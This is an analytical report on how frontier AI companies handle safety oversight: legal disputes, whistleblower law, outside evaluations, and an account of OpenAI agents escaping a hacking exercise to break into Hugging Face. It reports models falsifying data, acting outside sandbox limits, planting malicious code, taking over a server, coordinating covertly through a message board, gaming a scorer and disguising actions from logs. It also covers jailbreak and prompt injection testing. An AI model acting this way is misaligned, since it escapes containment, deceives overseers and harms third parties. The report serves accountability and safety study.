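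The first public dispute over this mechanism concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required for such a model. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

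OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, and it had explained this reading in the safety report released with the model.

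The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since the company admitted it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. The group added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him. Calvin later co-wrote the Not For Private Gain review that mentions the accusation, so these criticisms are not wholly independent.

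A company may explain an unclear sentence in its framework at any time. But if OpenAI's statement removed a safeguard that the framework had required, OpenAI had to publish the modified framework and justify the change within 30 days. SB 53 does not expressly require a company to publish a change before relying on it, so a company could argue that it made the change on the day of the launch and then had 30 days to publish it.

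Records from before the launch would help settle the dispute. OpenAI's explanation would be much more convincing if the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) had already read the rule as the company later did than if that reading first appeared in a draft of the safety report. OpenAI told Fortune that the SAG was among the internal experts who had confirmed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. This disclosure of the group's view was unusual, and the view supported the company. The disclosure concerned only one finding, so it does not establish what the SAG recommended about the release as a whole.

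In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no court is known to have ruled on the accusation since. California's November lawsuit is mainly about the Hugging Face break-in. It accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Xinhua's report describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules, and mentions neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex.

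SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty, but the older laws give the state other remedies too. The attorney general is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, surrender any profits from them, and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, whose board committee can halt releases. If the case goes ahead, the state may ask for that committee's records, which would probably reveal more about overrides than any transparency report.

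In May 2026, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework as its legal compliance document. Not For Private Gain points out that the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to work with outside evaluators, while the newer document says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input". The newer document also applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases, and omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level.

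When OpenAI published the document, it said that the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. This suggests that the company doesn't consider all of those practices enforceable under SB 53, although falsely claiming to have followed them could still violate the ban on misleading statements. Any company in OpenAI's position has a reason to narrow its legal commitments, because SB 53 penalises broken promises and sets few minimum standards for what a company must promise. However, the timing doesn't show that the February dispute led OpenAI to do so. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law basically requires companies to adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it.

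### The mission report and the prospectus

OpenAI must also publish an annual report on its mission, as it agreed to do when it restructured. The first was due about a year after the restructuring was completed in late October 2025. Not For Private Gain found that none had appeared by early September 2026.

This report would be an obvious place to disclose what the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has done, but OpenAI could write about medical research and grants and never mention a delayed model. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to state when and how the SSC required safeguards or delayed releases, its role in the decisions before the Hugging Face break-in, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The group also wants OpenAI to publish the board resolution that defines the committee's powers.

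The Foundation's directors could insist on these details. But the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an assessment of the first year under the California agreement, reports that nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board. Those nine may have approved the decisions in question.

Securities law also requires disclosure once a company sells shares to the public. In the United States, a company has to give investors a prospectus describing its business, management and the main risks of buying its shares. A prospectus for Anthropic's shares, for example, has to explain how the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects directors, because this limits what shareholders control. This is disclosure at the first level, and the company would need to report a particular override only if it mattered to investors, perhaps because a dispute over safety was likely to delay an important product or lead to a large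 lawsuit.

In a 2021 case about Alphabet, Google's parent company, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. An AI company could face a similar claim if it warned that its executives "may" release models against safety advice when they had already done so and it had cost the company money. Its lawyers might advise it to disclose the override or leave out the warning.

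OpenAI's planned share sale could reveal how far the SSC's approval right extends. Companies generally have to file their charter and their most important contracts with the prospectus, and the contract that grants this right might count as one of them. OpenAI could ask to keep some terms private, but the committee's power to stop a release seems important to anyone buying shares in a company whose main products are models.

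### What could an employee report?

If the company says nothing, the public or the authorities may have to rely on an insider. SB 53 bars companies from punishing certain employees for speaking up, or using contracts to silence them. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would presumably include the imagined testers and most of the advisory group. They may take their concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate or fix the problem.

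The employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An adviser who believed the weak filter could help someone make a biological weapon could report the launch on this ground, even if the chief executive had the right to order it. Thinking that six more weeks of testing would be wise probably would not be enough.

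The other ground is that the company has broken SB 53, for example by skipping a review that its framework required or falsely stating that the advisory group had supported the launch. A permitted override would not qualify. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees outside safety roles who report suspected violations, so an engineer on the product team could report the bypass.

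SB 53 also requires large developers to let the covered employees report concerns anonymously within the company, update them every month on the investigation, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report alleges wrongdoing by the chief executive, the company does not have to share it with the chief executive. The directors could therefore learn of an objection that the chief executive never passed on. At OpenAI, Kolter should see these reports too, since the SSC's chair must receive whatever the company's directors regularly receive.

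But quarterly reporting is too slow to stop a launch. If someone reported the override on 1 March, the directors might not hear of it until the end of May, when the public would already have been using the model for three months. An employee who wanted the board to act sooner would have to reach a director another way.

Employees who suffer retaliation have a fairly strong position in court. They need to show only that their report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. A court can also order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

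SB 53 does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper, as Kokotajlo did after leaving OpenAI. The attorney general may pass a whistleblower's report to the legislature, the governor or other authorities, but the report is exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the attorney general will publish anonymised, aggregated information about such reports each year. A whistleblower could therefore prompt an investigation without the public learning of an override.

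Illinois adopts similar protections from January 2027. Its act also amends the state's general whistleblower law to forbid retaliation against any employee for "disclosing or threatening to disclose in good faith any violation" of the AI act. Other clauses in the same section specify who must receive the information, but the new one does not. An employee could argue that it covers telling a journalist about an illegal bypass, although a court might read it more narrowly.

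New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees would have to rely on the state's general labour law. That law protects reports to supervisors and public bodies about illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of the AI Act and can protect people who go public, for instance when the public is in imminent danger or when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report.

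The special protections in California and Illinois are for employees. An outside evaluator who warned the imagined company about its filter, and later learned that the chief executive had overruled the advisory group, would apparently not qualify. The evaluator's contract with the company would largely determine whether they could tell anyone.

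## How are outside evaluators used now, and what are they allowed to see?

AI companies mostly ask outside evaluators to test models. Occasionally they ask them to review the company's written argument that a model's risks are low. Anthropic has also promised to commission checks on whether it follows its own safety framework. An evaluator's access depends on an agreement with the company, and the public usually learns only some of the terms.

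### Testing models before launch

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes tests by Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, a firm that specialises in attacking AI systems.

Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra for strategic deception and sabotage. It had access for three days, and for two of them it could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in about half of Apollo's samples that it was being tested, and a model may behave better than usual when it detects a test. Apollo concluded that, given this high level of test awareness and the short time available, the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about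 the model's alignment in either direction. It couldn't compare Astra's test awareness with Sol's because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought.

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would attack uninvolved organisations to finish a hard task. It simulated a cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models generated the network's responses, so no real system was at risk. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra acted outside the exercise's limits in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by inventing identities to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs.

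Astra often considered that the network might be fake. The result would be much less worrying if Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the network was fake. The institute was still testing this when OpenAI published its findings, so OpenAI launched Astra before one of its testers had finished interpreting a bad result. The company may have had good reasons, including the monitoring it had added.

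Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled against 1,810 prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an AI agent that reads it. The estimated success rate over 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

Testing a model with its safeguards on shows roughly what an attacker would face, and turning them off shows what it could do if the safeguards failed or somebody stole the model. In its accounts of the Apollo and UK tests, OpenAI does not specify which safeguards were active. None of the three accounts mentions internal documents or interviews with staff.

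It also matters which version evaluators test, because a company can change its safeguards afterward. In six hours of work on OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works across many requests. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and confirmed the fix through its own external red-teaming campaigns. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The outside test probably made the product safer, but the public has only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

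The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, also tests models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Executives have little room to disagree about a finding like this, but more about a result such as Astra's 60 runs in 499, where somebody has to judge how much the behaviour matters.

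### How Anthropic and Google compare

Anthropic has used some of the same testers. According to the Claude Opus 5 system card, the UK institute tested that model on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. METR examined the more recent Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In the summary of the two models' system card, Anthropic rates the risk from automated AI research as low and adds that METR "produced findings consistent with this assessment".

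Readers learn less from that phrase than from OpenAI's account of Apollo's three days. It could mean that METR agreed enthusiastically, or merely that it found nothing that contradicted Anthropic. In the same summary, Anthropic raises its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from very low to low, and attributes the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it named the UK institute among the bodies with early access and Apollo among the firms that had made independent assessments. Google did not state in the launch announcement how long these evaluators had or what they found.

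Ranking the three companies on this basis alone would be a mistake. OpenAI published an unfavourable result and a tester's doubts in its system card, while the most detailed outside criticism of Anthropic appears in METR's reviews of the company's risk reports. A company could learn more from commissioning one long review than from inviting several laboratories for a few days each.

Companies disclose even less about payment. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it offers to compensate its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. It does not mention payment in its accounts of the three Astra tests. METR's policy is to refuse payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepts free access to models. The British government funds the UK institute. Evaluators who take no fee still depend on companies for access, and a company can choose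 not to invite them back.

Giving outside evaluators generous access also carries risks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* concerns incidents in outside organisations' testing environments. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, refers to three incidents and 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic then wrote to every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, asking for changes in how they work. A company can therefore have an honest safety reason to limit what outsiders do with an unreleased model, but that reason doesn't justify stopping them from reading a memo.

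### METR's access to four companies

METR had broader access when it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report* between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start operating without permission, and whether anyone would stop them. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and review non-public evidence about the controls on them. A red-teamer also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

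METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public version, but they had no editorial control over METR's conclusions. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had not made it leave out anything important to those conclusions. Readers who can't see the redacted material therefore at least know whether METR thinks it matters.

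The table compares the engagements with the most detailed public terms.

| Engagement | Question | What the evaluator could use | Time | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, GPT-6 Astra | Does the model deceive or sabotage? | Near-final version; chain of thought for two days | Three days | Not disclosed; OpenAI published a summary |
| UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra | Does it attack systems outside its task, or sabotage safety research? | The model and its chain of thought, in simulations | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; OpenAI published a summary |
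| Gray Swan, GPT-6 Astra | Can hidden instructions hijack it? | Version with safeguards enabled | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; OpenAI published a summary |
| METR, *Frontier Risk Report* | Could agents escape control inside a company? | Internal models, chains of thought, non-public evidence | One-month assessment window | Companies approved disclosure of non-public evidence; no editorial control |
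| METR, Anthropic's February risk report | Does the evidence support a "very low" risk? | Internal documents and answers from staff | About seven weeks | Anthropic could redact or veto |

### Reviewing Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, setting out its case about how dangerous its models are and whether it should keep developing and using them. METR reviewed a pilot report on sabotage (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025) and a later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, for which it worked from an unredacted copy (METR, 2026).

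Of the outside reviews, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms under which it was done. It covers one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. The review accepts that conclusion but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it.

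METR's reviewers saw a good deal that the public could not:

- an internal review of the risk report
- some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research
- the questions in an internal staff survey, and details of how Anthropic followed up the answers
- material from the earlier sabotage review, including five passages redacted from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions

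They could also put questions to Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel.

The survey was Anthropic's main evidence. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and the survey would have appeared unanimously reassuring. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

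Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they meant, and reported that the five had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with those who gave the lowest answer. METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to play down the risk in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no particular reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

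The public report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. While answering METR's questions, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Readers of the public report could not have known this. METR (2026) objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been only slightly different: 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

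METR also criticized Anthropic for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development, without giving evidence that automation would reach AI research first. Anthropic had focused on whether a model could automate research completely, but METR pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and experiments while humans only chose the direction.

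METR agreed with the "very low" rating because it had evidence beyond Anthropic's original report. It had measured Opus 4.6's abilities in its own tests, and by then the model had been public for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. This is a concern for safety decisions because evidence from months of public use isn't available before a launch.

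Anthropic received METR's list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April METR produced two versions of the review. In the original, METR criticised the report as it stood. In the updated version, it assumed that Anthropic would correct the report by acknowledging the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the improvements to the model's tools. METR published both and advised readers to rely on the original.

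These corrections fixed the description of the survey but did not improve the survey itself. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's next risk report, in August, included a numerical test of how well models could substitute for its researchers, on which an internal model scored 62.8%. That score is more informative than a box marked "below 50%", though it isn't clear whether METR's criticism contributed to the change.

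A nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to redact sensitive information from METR's review and a general right to veto publication. Anthropic used neither right. METR could tell people throughout that it was reviewing the report, so a veto would have been noticeable. This is a decent safeguard against suppressing a whole review, but it would have done less to stop a reviewer from softening a paragraph to avoid a veto. METR says it wants companies to have only the right to redact in future reviews.

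### When Anthropic has to ask for a review

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July gives outside reviewers stronger rights than METR had in the spring. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They also assess whether the company's redactions are reasonable, which METR did not do for the section on automated research. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must approve the choice of reviewer.

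However, the policy requires a review only if a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Until a model does, the company can choose whether to invite reviewers, unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review. Anthropic gave the trust that power on 29 April (Anthropic, 2026).

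The trust had not used it for the August report, according to both Mowshowitz and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That report would have been a good candidate. In it, Anthropic disclosed several lapses, including the unfiltered contractor chats and a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. Anthropic also redacted an incident that Claude, its own model, had flagged as important in a review of the report. Anthropic deserves credit for revealing as much as it did, but an outside reviewer could have checked whether the redaction was justified and asked who had allowed the disclosed lapses.

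Even a full review might come too late to affect a decision. Anthropic has to send the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the LTBT, and it asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days. By the time they comment, the chief executive has already approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing outside reviews before the board and the LTBT consider a report.

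### The promise to check compliance

Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review "on approximately an annual basis" of whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic first made this promise in October 2024, so at least one review, and probably two, should have taken place by now.

No result of an outside review of Anthropic has become public. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish one, so reviews may have happened in private. Anthropic's October 2024 list of its lapses, which included evaluations it finished three days late, came from an internal review.

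A procedural review could still reveal quite a lot, because Anthropic's policy sets out a chain of approval. Staff draft the risk report and collect internal criticism of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the LTBT. If they justify going ahead largely on the grounds that other developers' models already create similar risks, both bodies must also approve the report.

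A reviewer could check each of these steps. In the imagined release, the reviewer would flag the February bypass but not the chief executive's override, as long as the right people had received the right documents. A procedural reviewer might even have a copy of the rejected recommendation, but would have no duty to ask whether rejecting it was sensible.

There is a case for starting with procedure, because a reviewer can establish fairly objectively whether a document reached the board, whereas two competent experts could disagree about a launch. The company seems to have little reason to keep the result of such a narrow check private, since "the board received the report on time" reveals nothing useful to competitors or attackers.

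### What the audit scores measured

Comparisons of companies' safety frameworks can make outside auditing look more established than it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% on external audit, Anthropic 75% and OpenAI 50%.

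These percentages measure written commitments, so a company could score 90% without ever having been audited, or zero despite using auditors if its framework leaves them out. Stelling and colleagues caution that documented commitments may not reflect practice, that they assessed the presence of commitments, not their quality, and that scoring involves judgement. The high scores for auditing are also unusual. The best overall score was Anthropic's 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the researchers found it unclear in most frameworks who had the final decision or a veto.

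The December 2025 scores are also dated now. Anthropic released a substantially rewritten policy on 24 February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, and has revised it four times since. The new policy kept the procedural review and added the rules on reviewing risk reports, so Anthropic might score higher now. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had not changed by September 2026, but OpenAI might well score below 50% if an assessor used its Frontier Governance Framework instead, which makes outside input optional.

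### Has anyone examined the decision itself?

There is no public record of an outside evaluator examining whether a board or chief executive at a frontier AI company was right to accept or reject safety advice.

METR's review of the February risk report came closest to examining how a company's leadership handles internal criticism. METR read an internal review of the report, a kind of document in which staff might object to a conclusion, but used it to judge Anthropic's evidence about Opus 4.6. METR graded claims about what the model could do and how much risk followed. It did not grade whether the chief executive had dealt properly with internal criticism. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in likewise concentrated on how OpenAI's agents behaved.

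Outside evaluators may have examined safety decisions privately. METR's reports to the four companies in its pilot are confidential, and if anyone carried out Anthropic's procedural reviews, they might have seen decisions by the chief executive. But the public can't rely on checks it doesn't know about, and neither METR's pilot nor the procedural reviews were meant to judge a decision on its merits.

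Anthropic gave METR unredacted text, internal criticism and answers from staff, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have shown it non-public evidence about their controls. Confidentiality therefore doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to an outside review of an override. For such a review, a company would need to add the advisers' final recommendation and the executives' written response, which are probably less useful to a competitor than much of what METR has already seen. It would also have to ask the reviewer a different question, about the conduct of the people who commissioned the review.

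## What did the Hugging Face break-in show about board oversight and outside investigation?

In the weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI staff made two decisions that, had they gone the other way, might have prevented the break-in. In June they let a hacking test continue after a security alert, and in July they restarted such tests after repairing a server that the models had taken over. The public knows about both decisions because OpenAI disclosed them. METR's outside investigation of the break-in examined the models' behavior, not the staff's decisions. OpenAI has not said whether its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) knew of either decision at the time.

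### How the break-in happened

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. OpenAI intended each AI agent to work alone, with no internet access. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do without them.

Some of the exercises were probably impossible, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could use an internal server that supplied software packages to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Hundreds of them then worked together to break into Hugging Face, where they ran commands on its servers and copied private code. OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributes most of this to a research model the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, played a smaller part.

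### What staff knew and decided

OpenAI published the technical report on 26 August, together with a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The table draws mainly on these two documents.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw or did | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Message boards: 5 August, in a conference talk. The team's observation: by 26 August |
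| 27 June | Responders to a security alert traced it to ExploitGym agents using the server as a message board. On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required | By 26 August |
| 5–6 July | After the server crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, and rebuilt it | The server software's maker heard of the flaw on 6 July; the public heard of the takeover by 26 August |
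| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests | By 26 August |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently without anyone at OpenAI noticing | Hugging Face announced an attack by AI agents on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents to the attack | 21 July |

OpenAI announced its involvement one day after discovering it, but the discovery itself was slow. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, three days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI took longer to disclose its earlier decisions; the advice of 27 June took up to 60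 days to become public.

The staff who gave that advice had some grounds for it. ExploitGym asks models to hack, so signs of hacking during a run are normal, and the responders knew of no victim outside the company. But OpenAI had designed the test to keep agents apart, and the responders had just found them communicating.

As far as the public knows, nobody overrode or bypassed the advice. Nobody is known to have recommended stopping the run, and no published rule clearly required the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to review it. A law requiring companies to disclose every override would therefore not have produced a notice about 27 June. The on-call responders who made this safety decision were several levels below the executives and directors mentioned in OpenAI's framework.

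The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a server. It blocked the routes it had found and rebuilt the machine, which incidentally wiped the agents' message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. But one team had seen it in May, and the June responders had also identified it. The agents had a new message board by 8 July.

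OpenAI has not said who approved the restart. In August it promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that the old rules were unclear. On 27 June the run continued because nobody found a sufficient reason to stop it. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

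OpenAI had also chosen earlier not to monitor its models' written reasoning during these tests, though it monitored many of its models at other times. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It does not say who chose to leave the tests unmonitored or whether anyone objected.

On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had given earlier warnings. What this shows about the company's leadership depends on who received them. If the warnings got no further than a team manager, OpenAI was bad at passing on bad news, but if an executive heard a recommendation to stop and decided to continue, the executive overrode it. Not For Private Gain also quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

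OpenAI accepts some blame, although its two August documents differ on how much. It writes in the technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the shorter account that they "should have".

### What did the SSC know?

OpenAI has described the committee's role after the break-in only in general terms. In its public announcement and later updates, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the SSC on new restrictions in its research systems, and that the committee was overseeing the company's review. It promised to discuss the completed review with both the SSC and the SAG. The technical report adds that the investigation and repairs went through the company's "established safety governance processes", then explains what the two bodies normally do.

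"Oversight" could mean anything from the directors listening to a weekly briefing to their choosing the investigators, setting the questions and sending back a draft they found too lenient. OpenAI worked with outside lawyers and experts hired to assist them, including the security company CrowdStrike. It mentions no investigator who worked for the SSC, which has no known full-time staff.

Even less is known about the period before 21 July. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI had told the SSC about the earlier failures to contain its models. The committee probably didn't know about the message board when the tests resumed, since the leaders of the incident response apparently didn't either. It could have heard about the server takeover on 5 July, but OpenAI had less than two days to inform the directors, answer their questions and get their approval before restarting. The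 company may not have needed that approval, because the SSC's approval right may not cover tests of a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

After the break-in, OpenAI locked away the research model and paused some of its training. The SSC may have insisted on these steps, which would mean it acted as a check on the company, or executives may have taken them first and told the committee afterwards. The new incident response plan leaves open how the committee will learn of the next incident. OpenAI promises to specify which safety and security teams must respond, but the published outline of the plan gives the SSC no role in deciding whether to stop or restart a run.

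### What METR investigated

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to analyse the incident, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their investigation in unusual detail.

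The outside investigators took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also questioned nine researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model that had done most of the hacking, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

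OpenAI had planned one two-day visit. In the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much fuller one. This is decent evidence that the company wanted an accurate answer to the questions it had agreed to.

There were seven of those questions:

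- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the design of ExploitGym contributed

OpenAI requested the last one. None of the seven is about a decision that a person at OpenAI made during the incident. METR and OpenAI agreed to leave out how well the safeguards worked, how OpenAI had investigated, and what it planned to fix.

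Fortune reports that OpenAI limited the work to 7–13 July, but METR gives the official period as 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the transcripts dating from 7 July or later. The official period included both the advice of 27 June and the restart, so the dates did not stop the investigators from examining them. The investigators were on site and talking to staff, but they had no mandate to ask who had made either decision.

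### What METR added to OpenAI's account

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had said in July that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. Many agents already had the answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got it. Better protection of the answers would not have stopped those agents.

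OpenAI's and METR's accounts appear to conflict on one point. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained actions the agents had successfully disguised. The cases were small experiments, and the two organizations may mean different logs. Still, someone relying on OpenAI's account alone would have had no reason to question that claim.

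METR acknowledges weaknesses in its work. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the analysis. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had to let OpenAI redact non-public information and limit them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

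Pressure to preserve future access may matter more, though it is less visible. The investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which sentences they softened.

One commenter on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested that the law might have to require this after serious incidents. METR has called for investigations that also examine whether training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's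 planned fixes would work. It expects these could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such an investigation would reveal much more about the model, but it would cover the questions about 27 June and 7 July only if someone added them.

METR and OpenAI published their reports on the same day. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking it was not part of METR's assignment. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but must rely on OpenAI's account of how its own staff acted.

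### What a lawsuit could bring out

California can legally demand documents that METR could only request. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI, possibly in response to the investigation, acknowledged far more incidents to it than the company had disclosed publicly.

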